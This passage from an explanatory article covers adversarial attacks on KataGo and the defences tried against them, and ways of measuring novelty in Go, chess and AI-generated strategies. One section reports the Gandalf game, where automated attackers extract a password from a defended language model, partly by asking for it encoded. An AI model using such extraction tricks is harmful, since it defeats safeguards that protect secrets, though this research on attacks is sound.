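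KataGo is vulnerable because it trained almost entirely against itself. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent that plays both colours equally often can win more than half its games against an equilibrium strategy. The attacker's 97% win rate is far above that limit. Self-play probably doesn't give the coverage that Cui and Du's theorem requires, because it includes only the deviations that KataGo itself tries, and a program that plays well is unlikely to play the attacker's poor opening moves.

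### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker's search also used KataGo's network, so it planned against KataGo rather than the program it was playing.

The attack transferred far better when people played it. The team's Go expert studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack to defeat several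 programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt, which was made by the Chinese company Tencent.

The attacker therefore found a general strategy. People can describe it, adapt it to the position on the board and use it against programs that the attacker never played.

### Whether the winning play was in KataGo's data

The KataGo network in these tests had learned from about 57 million games of self-play. Wang and colleagues say that rings are possible but very uncommon in normal play, though they don't count how many of the self-play games contained a captured ring. They conjecture that the games in the pass attack were very different from KataGo's self-play games.

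Indirect evidence supports them. KataGo predicted the result much less accurately during most of a game it lost to the cyclic attack than during self-play. The pass attacker's own network accurately predicted final scores that KataGo's network got wildly wrong, so the same kind of network can learn to judge such games. When KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, the original attacker's win rate against a version without search fell from 100% to 6%.

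This evidence is consistent with the attacker's play being either very rare in the training data or absent from it. KataGo's self-play games are public, so researchers could search them for rings that one side surrounded and captured. Until someone does, the strongest justified claim is that the attacker reached positions that KataGo's training had barely covered.

Poor coverage is also only part of the explanation. KataGo has since trained on many ring positions and still loses to new versions of the attack. To a person, these versions are the same trick and equally easy to stop, but KataGo's network doesn't generalise smoothly from one to another. How new a strategy is therefore depends on which differences count, so any measure of novelty has to define them.

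### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer began the first major defence in December 2022. He selected ring positions by hand and started 0.08% of self-play games from them, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker almost never won against KataGo when it used search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

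Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later versions and tried two defences of their own. The table gives the attackers' win rates as percentages. The compute column shows the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

| Defence | Attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
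| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91 | – | – |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65 | 27 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | – | 59 | 42 |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 81 | 4 | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78 |

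In the *gift attack*, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

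In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Another cyclic attacker then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. It was trained from an existing attacker, and the additional training used less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

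Tseng and colleagues next tried to exhaust the possible attacks. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker, but the next attacker always found a way to win, at least when KataGo searched very little. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds. The final KataGo was still superhuman, though slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

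The separately trained attacker started from an early version that did not yet use rings, and it never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, but it still developed a cyclic attack. Its low win rate at 4,096 visits suggests that the nine rounds gave some protection, although training can stall for a long time before an attacker suddenly improves.

The last defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, whereas a *vision transformer* can relate distant points directly. The team trained a transformer from scratch by self-play until it won two of three games against professionals. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it. Adapting the existing attacker took less compute than training the transformer, though the attacker's compute looks large by comparison because the transformer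 had little training. Self-play made the transformer both stronger and more vulnerable to the original attack.

Convolution is therefore not the cause, and self-play is a likely one. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, for example with PSRO, the method that Smith and Wellman extended with a world model. They also suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less compute, since KataGo learns to resist any fixed attack with little training.

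The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the team did not attack them. In late 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cited the original win rate of over 97% as its example of an attack on KataGo. It contrasts such attacks with MADRID, a faster method that trains no attacker and instead searches for situations that expose a program's weaknesses. It is still unknown whether the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 can withstand a newly trained attacker.

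## How novelty is measured in games and beyond

As the attacks on KataGo show, anyone who calls a strategy new has to decide which differences count. They also need a *reference set*, the recorded behaviour they compare the strategy with. Researchers use "new" for at least three claims.

- *New to the training data*: the program's data lack the strategy, because it is a new combination, includes an untried action or enters an unrecorded region.
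- *New to human practice*: people have never played it, or hardly ever do.
- *New and useful*: it is new in one of these senses and also works better than the known alternatives.

A strategy can be new to the program that finds it, new to people, or effective, and any one of these can be true without the others. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it could discover an opening that was new to it but that people had played for centuries. A random series of Go moves is almost certainly new to everybody, but it is a losing strategy.

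### The probability of move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo had learned first from thousands of expert human games and then from games against versions of itself. It learned from the human games to estimate how likely a person is to play each move, and Google puts that probability at 1 in 10,000 for move 37.

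This is decent evidence that the move was unusual for people, but weaker evidence that the training data lacked such moves, because a million similar positions would contain about a hundred moves of that probability. The figure also leaves out AlphaGo's games against itself, which were part of its training.

Nobody can check such an estimate by looking up the position, because long before move 37 a professional game has nearly always reached positions that appear in no earlier recorded game. The network has to generalise from positions it treats as similar. A researcher could test its estimates by gathering many moves to which it gave about this probability and counting how often people played them. Even among 100,000 such moves, people should have played only about ten if the estimates are accurate.

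Unlikely moves can also be less rare as a group than the probability of any one of them suggests. About 325 points are empty at move 37. If 300 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person would choose one of the 300 about 3% of the time. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, also had an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. A low probability therefore shows that a move is surprising, whichever side played it, and is not a sign of knowledge specific to machines.

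Whether move 37 was good is a separate question. AlphaGo rated the move highly. Its search favours moves that people are likely to play, so the move's estimated value must have been high enough to outweigh its low probability, as Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* AlphaGo also won the game, but one win can't show how much a single move contributed. A better test would be to play many games from that position between equally strong programs, half starting with move 37 and half with the most likely human move.

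### Why long sequences look improbable

Multiplying probabilities along a sequence makes almost anything look new. If a player makes ten choices that each have a probability of 0.2 under the model of the data, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, though no step is unusual. Even six such choices have a joint probability of 1 in 15,625, which is lower than the probability of move 37. If five options are equally likely at every step, every sequence of ten has a probability of about one in ten million, and the player is certain to produce one of them.

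A fairer measure is the average *surprise* per step, where the surprise of a choice with probability p is −log₂ p. A choice with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 2.3, and move 37 has a surprise of 13.3. Ten choices with a probability of 0.2 each still average 2.3, even though the whole sequence is very unlikely. Researchers can compare a sequence's average with that of recorded games.

But averaging can hide a single important step. One move like move 37 among 99 ordinary ones raises the average surprise only from 2.32 to 2.43, so the largest surprise in the sequence is also worth reporting.

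### The first departure from recorded play

A simpler method uses no model of the data and finds the first move that makes a game's sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They studied the first 60 moves of each game and defined the *Novelty Index* as 60 minus the number of the move that makes the sequence new. If the first nine moves match an earlier game and the tenth makes the sequence new, the index is 50.

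Each move's quality score, computed with KataGo, is 100 minus the difference in percentage points between the player's chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and after the move played. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97.

The Novelty Index drifted downwards for decades, as expected, since a growing record of games makes it harder to depart from earlier play early in a game. It rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. The quality of play also rose, after changing comparatively little in the previous 66 years. Both trends are measured after accounting for differences between individual players.

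Shin and colleagues then tested whether the two changes were connected. They estimated how quality depended on the period, whether a move was the novel one in its game, and the combination of the two, controlling for the player and the move number. Their estimates imply the following percentage-point differences in quality from familiar moves in the earlier period.

| | Before superhuman programs | Afterwards |
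|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60. For most of the period, novel moves were on average more than half a point worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they were about a tenth of a point worse. The study therefore doesn't show that a new move is better than a known one.

The novel moves themselves also cannot account for much of the overall improvement. Each game has only one among roughly 60 moves studied, so their extra gain of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average. Novelty could still matter indirectly, since an early novel move leads to unfamiliar positions and this method counts every later move as familiar. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. The study has no comparison group of players without access to the programs, so other changes in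 the same years could have contributed.

### Were the players just copying?

Professionals might have memorised the programs' moves, which would then be new to the human record but not to the players. To check for this, Shin and colleagues dropped the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The rise in quality remained, and novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game than before. Players improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be of little help. They also improved between moves 21 and 50, and by move 21 the sequence is new in 99% of games.

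They also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before the programs' arrival, so that human moves copied from these sequences would no longer count as novel. The trend hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence against wholesale copying, though 600,000 moves make up only 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and professionals could have studied many others.

The measure's main weakness is that it recognizes only exact matches. If two players reach a known position by playing the usual moves in a different order, the sequence counts as new. A blunder on the third move scores 57, higher than a brilliant idea on the thirtieth. Nearly every game becomes new by move 21, so only the timing of the novelty carries much information. For the same reason, finding no exact copy of the cyclic attack in KataGo's self-play games would not show that the attack was new.

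### How much two human samples differ

Some of the difference between two sets of games is due to chance, and Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017) measured how much in *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*. They described each move by the stones on the eight points around it, which gives 1,107 patterns when rotations, reflections and swapped colours count as the same. They linked patterns that players used in succession in the same area of the board. Then they ranked the patterns by how often a random walk along the links would visit them, and compared the rankings from different sets of games.

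The table gives the typical difference in a pattern's rank for the top half of the list. Two random rankings would differ by about 450 places. The computer games come from Gnugo, a fairly weak program, playing itself.

| Sets compared | 4,000 games per set | 1,000 games per set |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 44 | 67 |
| Gnugo and Gnugo | 24 | 44 |
| Human and Gnugo | 193 | 199 |

Human games differ from Gnugo's far more than two groups of human games differ from each other, so the difference isn't sampling noise. But a weak program can be as distinctive as a strong one, so the difference isn't evidence of skill.

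Coquidé and colleagues also report that 50 AlphaGo games differed considerably from human play. However, the human baselines came from samples of at least 1,000 games, and the table shows that smaller samples differ more by chance. A fair baseline would use 50 human games. The human players were amateurs, so some of the difference may reflect AlphaGo's strength and would also appear between amateurs and professionals.

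Small patterns also don't capture large shapes, such as the ring in the cyclic attack. The ring stretches over much of the board, and each small piece of it may look ordinary.

### Distance inside AlphaZero's network

A plan can be new even if every move and local pattern in it is familiar. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new plans in AlphaZero's chess by studying the list of numbers its network computes for each position. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. For each set, they calculated the *rank*, the number of independent directions in which the lists vary. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the first two.

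| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the position itself) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, before the network splits | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20, towards the evaluation | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21, towards the evaluation | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23, towards the choice of move | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, the representations of positions from AlphaZero's games vary in 5% more directions than those from human games, though the positions themselves are about equally varied. Schut and colleagues treat this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games.

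However, these directions come from AlphaZero's network, which learned from AlphaZero's games. That training would favor finer distinctions among positions common in those games than among positions typical of human play. A network trained on human games might produce the opposite result. Comparing two separate sets of human positions would also help, as it did in Go.

The next step was to find individual concepts, each defined as a direction v in the network's internal space that separates the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected.

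1. Take positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
2. Run the tree search, and keep the best line along with several inferior ones.
3. Find the direction v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth, where z⁺ is the network's internal state on the chosen line and z⁻ its state on an inferior one. If the plan is to avoid something, reverse the inequality.
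4. Check that the concept is teachable. Train an early version of AlphaZero, which agrees with the final one in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, on some of those positions, and test it on the rest.
5. Calculate a novelty score.

The novelty score depends on how well each set of games can reconstruct the concept. Take the k main directions from the human games and combine them to get as close to v as possible. The squared distance that remains is the human error. Do the same with AlphaZero's games. Then

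novelty = (human error) − (AlphaZero error).

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.25, the score is 0.05. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every thousand. For the concepts that survived, the early network learned more from positions chosen to illustrate the concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This is good evidence that the directions contain something a program can use.

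The novelty filter is much more lenient because it accepts any positive difference, so human games may contain nearly all of a concept that passes. And because the concepts come from AlphaZero's own search, AlphaZero's games are likely to reconstruct most of them better. Passing the filter supports the claim that a concept is somewhat more typical of AlphaZero than of people, which is much weaker than the claim that it is new to human practice.

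### Searching for novelty directly

Some programs test for novelty as they search and use the result to select what to keep. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write strategies as computer programs for both sides of a game. In Car Tag, the first of their two games, a fast car with a wide turning circle has 1,000 time steps to catch a slower opponent that can turn freely.

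Their most successful method, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps an archive of strategies for each side and judges each newcomer as follows.

1. The language model sees some existing strategies and a recent result, and writes a strategy meant to differ from them.
2. A second model turns the text of the new program into a list of 64 numbers, and the method finds the programs in the archive with the closest lists.
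3. The language model judges whether the newcomer is really new compared with those neighbours.
4. A new strategy joins the archive. One that isn't new replaces its nearest neighbour if it performs better.

A second version uses the same novelty test but ignores performance. A third only tries to improve one strategy per side. A fourth, the control, asks the language model for new strategies without showing it any results.

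Dharna and colleagues compared the four by reducing the 64 numbers to two and dividing the resulting map into 625 squares. Coverage is the number of squares that contain a strategy. A combined score is the sum of the win rates of the best strategy in each square, divided by 625, with empty squares counting as zero. A method that fills 100 squares with win rates of 50% scores 0.08, slightly more than the 0.072 for one that fills 50 squares with win rates of 90%.

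Each method generated 250 strategies per side in each of three runs. The two methods that searched for novelty covered more of the map than the other two (p = 0.004 for pursuers and 0.007 for evaders). The quality-diversity method had the highest average combined score, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders. Its best strategies matched or beat the human-designed ones, although the differences between methods in a tournament of champions could have been due to chance. Searching for novelty while ignoring performance covered the map well but produced poor evaders, so strategies that count as new on this map aren't necessarily useful.

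Novelty here is judged against the archive from the same run. Many of the strategies use textbook methods, such as tree search or the Kalman filter (a standard way to track a moving object from noisy measurements), and Dharna and colleagues suspect that the language model had seen plenty of such controllers in training. The results don't show that the strategies are new to the training data or to human practice.

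Comparing the text of programs is also risky, because two differently written programs can drive the car along the same path, and changing one number in a program can alter its behaviour completely. The sample chases in the paper look varied, which is reassuring, but a map based on the car's paths would be a more direct measure.

### When a language model fails to produce an answer

The second game, Gandalf, gives some evidence about the language model's training data. An attacker tries to get a password out of a language model protected by one of seven levels of defence. The table shows the median win rates, in percent, of the best attackers over four runs.

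| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 70 | 70 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 25 | 80 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Improvement only | 70 | 60 | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| No feedback | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four methods always won at levels 1 and 2. The version without feedback failed completely from level 5 onwards, so Dharna and colleagues infer that the solutions are probably missing from the language model's training data. This inference is shaky, because a model can have seen a trick and still not produce it when the request contains no information about what has failed so far. The experiment does show that feedback from play led to attacks that repeated requests did not produce.

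Level 7 combines the defences of levels 3 to 6. The methods found attacks that beat each of those levels separately, but none that beat them all. The attacks that beat levels 3 and 4 made the model give the password in code, but they asked for it openly enough for levels 5 and 6 to catch them. Combining known parts was easy for the warehouse cart, but can be much harder when the parts interfere with each other.

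### What grandmasters made of AlphaZero's ideas

Expert players can recognise the same idea in positions that look quite different, which is impossible by counting moves or patterns. Schut and colleagues tested four top grandmasters on concepts extracted from AlphaZero. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

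| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier. Some of the early networks trained on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no control, so they may have learned AlphaZero's general style of play rather than particular concepts.

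In one puzzle, AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in a way that seemed new. It attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. People have long used bishop moves to provoke weaknesses like this. In one line, the weakened pawn structure lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and carry on developing the other pieces. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

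The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new". Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that one of AlphaGo's moves convinced him the program was creative. Hindsight can bias such comments. An expert who knows that a superhuman program chose a move will look for its merits, and may find depth in a move that would have seemed like a mistake if a student had played it. A fairer test would mix the program's moves with moves by strong players and collect the experts' opinions before revealing who played what or who won.

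The grandmasters answered the first round of puzzles before they saw AlphaZero's moves, so that round avoids this problem. They missed 39 of 52. But Schut and colleagues had selected hard positions, and even a well-known idea can be hard to spot. To show that a plan is new to human practice, someone would have to search human games for earlier examples, using a description broad enough to cover the plan in other positions.
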